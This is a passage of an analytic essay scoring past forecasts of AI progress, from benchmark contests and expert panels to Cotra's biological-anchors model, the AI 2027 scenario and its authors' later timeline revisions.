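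Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did, although he thought he was more optimistic than most of his colleagues. His doctoral student Alexander Wei predicted a score of 30% by July 2025 and considered everyone else too optimistic. AI passed Wei's figure within about a year. By July 2025, Wei was leading the OpenAI team whose model reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) records that he recalled his old forecast when he announced the result.

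The forecasters had some reason for caution in 2021. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Anyone who extended that trend would have predicted a small gain.

Steinhardt corrected his error quickly. In mid-2022 he forecast the scores for July 2023, and the results fell near the middle of his range, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. But according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters in his follow-up contest underestimated progress again. So did the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, even though they could already see how badly the previous year's forecasts had missed.

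### Metaculus and the direction of the errors

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament of 111 questions about AI, with prize money, on Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of many users. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) checked where each actual value fell within the range that Metaculus had predicted. Over the whole set, the values were spread evenly across those ranges, as they should be for an unbiased forecaster, but this was because errors in different subjects cancelled out. Progress on benchmarks was faster than predicted, while growth in computing power and in the number of research papers was slower. Economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, were slightly below the forecasts.

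The forecasts were not very good in either direction. On the site's logarithmic score, a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the allowed range gets 0. The AI forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. About 30% of the AI forecasts did no better than the even spread.

Prieto is cautious about concluding that AI improves quickly on tests while its effects elsewhere lag behind, because some of the non-test measures are poor indicators of AI progress. Several computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest have no graphics processors, the chips generally used to train AI. Counts of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. Most of the questions also came due before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4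 or very soon after.

A July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus had found weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress. But a bias measured in one period is an unreliable guide to the next, and anyone who lowered their forecasts to compensate would have done even worse than Steinhardt's superforecasters over the following year.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In a survey by the AI Digest, an online publication, 421 people forecast at the start of 2025 what would happen by the end of the year. They were recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter, and the survey attracted people who expected rapid progress. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, about 17 years before the median date in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Epoch AI compared the AI Digest respondents' median forecasts with the results.

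| Benchmark | Tasks | Score in early 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple office and computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely difficult mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

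Two of the five medians were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The largest error was 20 percentage points, on the cybersecurity test Cybench. Some respondents had assumed that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on it because such scores would attract scrutiny.

The overall forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly by luck, because it combined two groups with errors in opposite directions. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median answer before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median answer after it was about 10% above.

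The clearest failure was the revenue forecast. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8 times. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

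Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges did contain it, which is close to good calibration. Only 58% of the revenue ranges did, so the revenue forecasts were overconfident as well as too low.

The forecasters overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers from medium to high during the year. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that its models could meaningfully help beginners cause such harm.

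### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) roughly every month since the summer of 2025. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and the institute also asks the public the same questions. Because the panel stays largely the same, the institute can see whether individual members change their minds, which the AI Impacts surveys can't show.

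In April and May 2026 the panel estimated whether, and when, most of its members would agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a demanding definition of AGI. The system must be on sale, outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, and cost no more than five times as much as their labour.

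The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Once the experts' 20% chance that it doesn't is included, the overall probability reaches 50% only at the 62.5% point of their conditional forecast (0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625). That is halfway between their 50% point, 2050, and their 75% point, 2065, so their unconditional median date is about 2057.

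The panel revised a forecast of AI's importance by 2040, although the title of the institute's article suggests that it moved to an earlier date for AGI. Panellists used a ten-level scale by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Over nine months, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by as much.

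These changes are small compared with the panel's short-term errors during the same months. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

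Something similar happened with time horizons. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that an AI can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the spring 2026 survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

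### Todd's scoring of the panel and himself

Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025. In October 2026 he compared his and other panellists' forecasts with what had happened.

| Question | Most panellists | Todd | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Below 32% | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Below 23% | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April |
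| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% | Range included the outcome | 5.7% |

(The Forecasting Research Institute's lower figure for LiveCodeBench Pro may refer to a different set of problems, since the benchmark changes over time.)

Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, so that forecast was more than three years too slow. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, and it solved one in September 2026. He thinks he may have been too optimistic only about revenue, where his median forecast for the leading AI companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026.

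In his ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. This agrees with the 2022 tournament, but the gap between superforecasters and experts may have closed since. In the spring 2026 survey, superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did, and their date for AGI was also slightly earlier.

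Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Second, he had thought about benchmark scores in the wrong units. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months, it reaches 64% after two and a half years. A forecaster who expected it to gain two points every six months would predict 12%. Doubling has to slow down as a score approaches 100%, but by then that forecast would already be far too low.

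He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate, but those forecasts have been tested for less than a year.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Olympiad

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about how suddenly AI will advance. In November 2021 they looked for a question on which their forecasts would differ, with credibility rather than money at stake, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's contest would win gold under the contestants' time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

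In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from February 2022, Christiano said in advance how the result would change his views. If an AI won gold, he would raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump to far more powerful AI, from 30% to about 50%. He would also give Yudkowsky, who had assigned the event twice the probability, one "bit" of credit, meaning that someone who had trusted the two equally would then trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI won, the ratio would be 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, or about 1.1 to 1. One reader objected that doubling was far too much for a question that neither man had studied for long. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to change one's trust very little.

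He set out the detailed terms in July 2025 on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet. The AI had to solve enough problems for gold without partial credit, in 4.5 hours a day, and its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems. Traders put the chance at 45%. OpenAI and Google then announced that their models had each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The Olympiad's president confirmed Google's score. Christiano accepted that he had lost, and the market resolved in December.

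Shortly before the result, Christiano had explained why his estimate was low. In 2021 he had first thought that gold by 2025 was out of reach, and he raised his estimate only after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He called this "a classic case of overestimating difficulty for tasks in your domain", and he thought a wish to stay consistent had then kept his estimate low. Yudkowsky had also picked the prediction he disagreed with most. But Christiano thought these errors mattered less than the progress, which had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

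His forecast was better than many that nobody challenged in public. It was close to the 8.6% that experts gave in the 2022 tournament and more than three times the superforecasters' 2.3%. He also gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem. In 2025 that was the sixth problem, and neither model solved it.

### Caplan and Barnett on exams

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT his latest labour economics midterm, and it got a D. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan argued from base rates that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what was promised, and compared enthusiasm for AI to mass hysteria. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, bet him $500 that he was wrong.

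By 30 January 2029, an AI of Barnett's choice will take Caplan's six most recent midterms, once each. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A on at least five. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can throw out an unfair exam and replace it with an older one. Barnett paid his $500 in advance. If Caplan loses, he returns it and pays another $500.

Three months later, OpenAI's new model GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, a clear A that would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that "base rates have clearly failed me". He would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He didn't concede, because he still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett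 also gave the answers an A, but he wasn't yet sure that GPT-4 was good enough to win the bet.

Caplan first suspected that GPT-4's training data included the answers, which he had published on his blog. Friends told him that the data was not that recent. He then ran a better test, giving GPT-4 the exam for a new course with no earlier exams, and it got the highest mark in the class. "This is the real deal," he concluded in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

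His base rate gave AI at most a 5% chance of being an exception. Raising 5% to even odds requires evidence that is 19 times as likely if AI is an exception as if it isn't. An A six years ahead of schedule, repeated on an unseen exam, could reasonably count for that much. One of his readers had objected at the start that someone who always predicts that a new technology will disappoint will be right 95% of the time, but will miss every important one until it is obvious.

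### Do benchmarks exaggerate progress?

Another of Caplan's readers doubted that exam results mean anything, arguing that the skills that earn an A overlap little with those needed at work. Many people respond the same way to the whole record of missed benchmark forecasts. They argue that AI companies train their models to do well on tests, so scores rise quickly while the models' usefulness rises slowly.

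The forecasts still count as errors, because the organisers asked what the scores would be, not how much they would matter. A forecaster who believed that companies would train for the tests had a reason to predict higher scores. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey reasoned this way about SWE-bench Verified, the one benchmark on which the median forecast was too high.

The reply is more convincing as a warning about what the scores mean. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the Olympiad gold showed little new ability. A coach of the American team, who rates each problem's difficulty, gave ratings of 5 to 25 to the five problems the models solved in 2025 and 50 to the sixth. Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 that May, and an earlier Google system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had so many easier problems.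 The models' main advance was in reliability, because they wrote five complete proofs without a logical gap and had only one submission for each.

GPT-5.2's score on LiveCodeBench Pro may be less impressive than it looks for a similar reason. A reader of the institute's article noted that the hard set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, but earlier models had already solved three between them.

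Measures outside the benchmarks support the objection most for effects on the wider economy and least for mathematics. Revenue and the share of work tasks done with AI both grew faster than forecasters expected, which is hard to explain if only test scores were improving. But employment and GDP changed as little as most of them had predicted, and the public worried less than predicted. In mathematics, Todd had expected a larger gap between answering difficult questions with known answers and having new insights, but AI went from scoring 40% on FrontierMath to solving famous open problems in about nine months.

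It also affects what we can learn about AGI from the benchmark results. Some people expect AGI late because they think benchmarks will rise slowly. Others, such as Mechanize co-founder Ege Erdil, expect it late because they doubt that benchmark scores measure progress towards it, so rising scores give them little reason to change their minds. In the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly more accurately than people who expected it by then, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

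Testing these views against each other would require near-term questions on which their holders predict different results, and such questions are hard to find. Christiano and Yudkowsky chose the Olympiad because they couldn't find a better question on which their predictions differed, though Christiano thought it had little bearing on their deeper disagreements.

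## Forecasting models and scenarios graded by their authors

A forecasting model derives its date from stated assumptions, such as how fast computing gets cheaper, so anyone can compare those assumptions with events and see which ones failed, often decades before the date arrives. When a panel's median date turns out wrong, the mistake is harder to find because every panellist had different reasons. A scenario describes one possible course of events, and if it includes enough figures, readers can check how closely events match it.

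### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra used a model with four inputs to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI. She defined this as AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, at 20–30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable.

| Input | Central assumption |
|---|---|
| Computation needed to train the AI with 2020 methods | Somewhere between about 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ operations |
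| Algorithmic progress | Better methods halve the computation needed every two to three years |
| Price of computation | Halves about every two and a half years |
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025, then doubling every two years, up to 1% of the largest national economy |

The range for the first input comes from biology. The low end, about 10²⁴ operations, is what a brain performs in its first 30 years (about a billion seconds) at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. The high end is a guess at all the computation that animals' nervous systems did during evolution. Cotra gave these two extremes a combined weight of only 15%, and gave most of the rest to estimates of how much computation it would take to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain.

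The other three inputs determine E(t), the computation that the largest project could afford in year t, measured in 2020 terms:

E(t) = spending × operations per dollar × gain from better algorithms.

The chance that transformative AI is affordable by year t is the probability that the compute needed is no more than E(t). Under the assumptions in the table, E(t) grows about tenfold every two and a half years after 2025. Cotra's median date was about 2050.

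In August 2022 she moved it to 2040, mainly because she had changed her mind about the first input. She now had a lower bar in mind, AI that could automate AI research, and she thought that kinds of training that use less compute might be enough to reach it. Unexpectedly fast progress on the MATH benchmark also influenced her.

Algorithmic progress now looks like the input that was furthest off. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computation needed for a given level of language ability about every eight months. Over five years, that reduces the computation needed about 180-fold, compared with fourfold if each halving takes two and a half years. At the growth rate Cotra assumed for the years after 2025, E(t) would take about four years to make up the difference. Her figure for spending was much closer. Sam Altman said that GPT-4, released in 2023,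 cost more than $100 million to train, a level that forecasters in the 2022 tournament had not expected until about 2030.

Tom Davidson later built a model that used the same method but also let AI speed up its own development. With his original settings, it gave a date of 2040. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms both advanced faster than Davidson had assumed, and with updated figures his model gives a date about a decade earlier, in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

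That post also credits forecasts based on the brain with a "surprisingly good track record", which overrates them. In 1988 Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Shane Legg both predicted dates in the late 2020s, which have not yet passed.

### Whether the late dates guided funders

Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized Cotra's report in 2021, arguing that the amount of computation done by brains or by evolution is not useful for estimating how much an AI needs. He declined to give a date of his own, but said that if she insisted on knowing which way she was wrong, her timelines were too long. In 2025 he argued that Open Philanthropy had put its money and reputation behind the view that AI was probably more than thirty years away and had less than a 10% chance of ending in ruin.

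People who knew the foundation from the inside disputed this. One wrote that many staff had expected AI sooner than that, and that most of the money for AI safety had gone to work aimed at early and dangerous scenarios because the staff thought they could do more about those. Someone who helped build Davidson's model recalled that its basic argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021. The model came out about two months after ChatGPT because the foundation spent a year on additions and review, not because it was waiting for short timelines to become respectable.

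Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He pointed to a contest in which Open Philanthropy had invited people to change its mind about AI. By his account, it gave all the prize money to entries that argued for later dates or lower risk. Another participant recalled a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to the foundation took short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential.

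A foundation can have a late median forecast and still fund the right projects. If it gives early AI only a 20% chance, it may sensibly spend most of its budget on that case when there is more to be done about it. But outsiders saw the 2050 date and not the reasoning behind individual grants, so the report may have affected other people's plans more than the foundation's own. The accounts come from people with a stake in the answer, and a list of grants sorted by the AI dates used to justify them would be better evidence than more recollections. One participant also noted that Yudkowsky's scattered remarks implied a date of about 2028 to 2030, which could prove as wrong as Cotra's in the other direction.

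### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that forecasts AI developments year by year from 2022 to 2026. More than a year before ChatGPT was released, he anticipated models that reason step by step in text, training runs that cost $100 million, and American restrictions on chip exports to China. He also expected AI-driven propaganda to affect politics much more than it seems to have. He attached few probabilities to these events, so we can't judge from the scenario how well calibrated he was.

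Kokotajlo's second scenario appeared on 3 April 2025, after he left OpenAI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. OpenBrain automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year, and one of the scenario's two endings is a catastrophe.

The title *AI 2027* caused lasting confusion. Its authors as a group considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later because a forecast usually has a long tail of late dates. Someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably come after 2028. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining this. They didn't predict outright that AGI would arrive by the end of 2027, so the scenario shouldn't be graded as if they had. Yudkowsky thought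 the title sacrificed credibility for short-term attention.

### How the team measures its pace

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
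| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

For each quantitative prediction, they estimated a pace multiplier, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. In the scenario, for example, OpenBrain reached a $500 billion valuation about two months after the publication date. OpenAI took about six months, so the pace was roughly one third.

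Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule, and they didn't want these to dominate the result. This gave a pace of 58–66%, which they summarised as 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. The 65% figure therefore depends heavily on the choice to average by category, which is reasonable but debatable.

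They then stretched the rest of the scenario to match. At 65% of the pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 become 32 months, ending in December 2027. The same calculation moves the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The scenario's year of rapid change, from automated coding to superintelligence, would therefore last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

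The largest shortfall was in "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's own AI research. In the scenario, uplift reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026. The team estimated that actual uplift was at only 17% of the predicted level, partly because it had lowered its estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025, which put the starting point below the one in the scenario. A randomised trial by METR had found that open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use the AI tools of that time. A critic cited the 17% figure and objected that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weaker evidence of what AI can do in practice.

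*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review from the previous autumn, had estimated that the world was only about a month behind the scenario. It covered the earliest predictions, which were also the easiest.

By July 2026 the team's preliminary estimate had risen to 75%, and in August it gave a range of 70–90%. Some of that rise may come from which predictions were graded. The August grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, where the result was poor, and the computing predictions for late 2025. The team also recorded some clear misses. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, which the scenario places in mid-2026, and a survey used to measure public attention to AI had shown no increase.

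### Why one graph gives two results

Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that progress on time horizons, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, was either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on which prediction they use. Both figures rely on the same METR measurements.

The scenario came with a model of when a company would have a "superhuman coder". *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defines this as AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The model can produce thousands of time-horizon curves. The team published a graph with a single curve, meant to illustrate the cases in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. An anonymous blogger, titotal, pointed out that the curve didn't represent those cases well. The team agreed, apologised and paid titotal $500 for this and other corrections.

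Time horizons grew slightly faster than a typical curve from the model (1.04 times its pace) but about a third slower than the curve in the graph (0.66 times its pace). The graph's curve climbs about 1.6 times as fast as the model's typical curve. The 1.04 is the better test of the model's assumptions. But far more people saw the graph than ran the model, and a forecaster who wants credit for a public prediction has to accept being graded on what the public saw.

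### Later, then earlier

The team's main milestone since the end of 2025 has been the Automated Coder, AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. The table shows two of the authors' median dates, adjusted for whatever they think the model leaves out.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
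| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The delay in the first row came in December 2025, when the team replaced its April 2025 model. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. With Lifland's central estimates, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The December post breaks this delay down by cause.

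| Change to the model | Added delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | About 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | About 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | About 1 year |
| New estimates, mostly for time horizons | About 1 year |

The first change corrected an assumption the team had not noticed it was making. The old model implied that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast for ever. But researchers use up the easier ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. The old model also had a programming error in how it filled in the speed-up between the present and the arrival of the superhuman coder.

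Only 0.6 of the five years came from time horizons growing more slowly than the old model had predicted. Most of the rest came from things the team could have noticed in April 2025. Lifland had partly allowed for such mistakes. The model's median at the time was December 2028, but he gave 2030 because he suspected the model had unknown flaws.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates about a year and a half earlier, explaining in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI coding had progressed faster than the team expected. METR had long estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* (2026) reports much faster growth since 2024 on a revised set of tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

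Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also decided that an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of one year, not three, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In a simplified calculation that starts from 1.5 hours and counts 2,000 working hours in a year, AI needs about 12 doublings to reach three years and 10.4 to reach one year. Meeting the requirement therefore takes five and a half years under his old assumptions and three and a half under his new ones. About 16 months of the difference come from the faster measured trend and about nine from the lower requirement, which nobody can measure.

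### Three methods agree

The team had difficulty choosing a required time horizon, so it looked for other methods. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the team preferred, extrapolates how much faster programmers work with AI.

The calculation assumes that U − 1, the part of the speed-up U that AI adds, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put U at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the U needed for an Automated Coder at 20. U − 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, so the predicted date is May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date because it lets progress accelerate.

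All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, and he took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But he chose the estimates for all three, which makes the agreement weaker evidence than it seems. The authors concede in a footnote that they may have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the estimates.

The update says the forecasts had hardly changed, but Kokotajlo's median went from a little over two years away in April to fifteen months away in August. The authors also stated clearly for the first time that their dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Some had assumed this before and others hadn't, so any change from their earlier forecasts may come partly from the clarified assumption rather than from a change in their views.

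### The November surprise

Three months later the team moved its dates again because of a single report. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. They also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI's contribution alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

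*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that every version of its model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 below 4%, including the most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's settings. In a reconstruction of *AI 2027*, the pace does not reach 1.7 until April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). On this measure, the world was therefore five months ahead of the scenario, although it had trailed it all year.

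All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks before 2028.

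Several methods contributed to the new forecast:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic gives late 2027.
- Extending employees' own reports of how much faster they work gives mid-2028.
- Running the existing model and keeping only the simulations that match the 1.7 figure gives February 2027.

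The last method needs the most caution. If fewer than 4% of simulations match the evidence, the new date comes entirely from a small group that the team had considered extreme. Those simulations may have reached 1.7 for the wrong reasons, which would make their results for 2027 unreliable.

The evidence is also uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders can check the 1.9 against a published curve, but for the 80% they have to rely largely on METR's judgement. Different assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. If 80% of that smaller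 acceleration came from AI, the pace from AI alone would be about 1.3, and the model's failure would look much less serious.

### What went wrong with the model

Lifland and colleagues considered wrong estimates and flaws in the model's structure, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, suggests that AI may be helping with coding more than expected, or may be better at other parts of research. Some of Anthropic's researchers told METR that they now try ideas they would once have skipped because the code took a day or two to write. One approach is to give AI agents ten ideas at once.

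The largest change to the model in December 2025 reduced the effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. METR's estimate suggests that the team then set this effect too low. The old model had overlooked diminishing returns and contained a programming error, yet the scenario built alongside it came closer on this point than the corrected model did. The old errors may have been cancelling out another mistake, so that fixing them made this part of the forecast worse.

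Kokotajlo had felt uneasy about the correction. In December he wrote that he still intuitively expected roughly the events of *AI 2027*, delayed by a year or two, but that this intuition was probably wrong and he would mostly follow the model. The evidence so far suggests that his forecast would have been more accurate if he had relied on the model less.

Others think the team has now moved its forecast too far. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he argues that they concern automating AI research and don't show that this leads quickly to AI that beats experts at everything else. That second step may need data from other fields, which faster research can't supply. He therefore thinks METR's findings shouldn't change the minds of people who expected a late date for this reason. Tadepalli also suspects that much of Anthropic's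 progress comes from having more computing power for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, which is separate from computing power for experiments.

His first objection weakens the forecast for AI that outperforms experts in general much more than the forecast for superhuman AI researchers. Other forecasters' agreement adds little support to either. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several people who moved their dates earlier in the same weeks, but they were responding to the same report.

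### Scorecards for *Situational Awareness*

Kokotajlo's team grades its own work, while other people have graded *Situational Awareness*, an influential long essay written in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" because of trends in computing power and algorithms. He expected each trend to multiply the effective computation behind the best models by about 3.2 a year, or about ten when combined.

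Nathan Delisle checked Aschenbrenner's trends after one year and found them roughly supported, although individual models were up to about three times above or below the trend line. Jamie Harris reviewed the full range of claims in March 2026. A third scorecard, after two years, listed three of eight major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. Investment in data centres had grown faster than Aschenbrenner expected.

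The one prediction marked wrong was that open-source models would fade, leaving American companies with a lasting advantage. Chinese models that anyone can download were only three to six months behind the best closed ones. The grader admitted that the verdict depends on how one reads the essay, since Aschenbrenner was right if he meant only that the very best models would stay closed. The grader chose the broader reading because the essay's advice to closely guard AI secrets depends on it, and promised to reopen the verdict if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models. One reader objected that the leading companies do have an advantage, as shown by investors' willingness to fund them.

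Verdicts like these also depend on their timing. Aschenbrenner got no credit for revenue on the same scorecard, because he had sketched about $100 billion a year and Harris's most generous figure in March was $60 billion. By July OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion. Labels such as "on track" or "wrong" also don't show whether a prediction came true a month late or was years off, but the pace multiplier does.

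### Cotra's ten predictions for 2026

Cotra's more recent forecasts are easier to score than her 2020 report. In January 2026 she named two achievements for each of five kinds of task, one that she thought had about an 80% chance of happening during the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She reviewed these forecasts in August for Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

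| Kind of task | Easier prediction (80%) | Harder prediction (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | *Slay the Spire 2* like a practised top player: not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: no |
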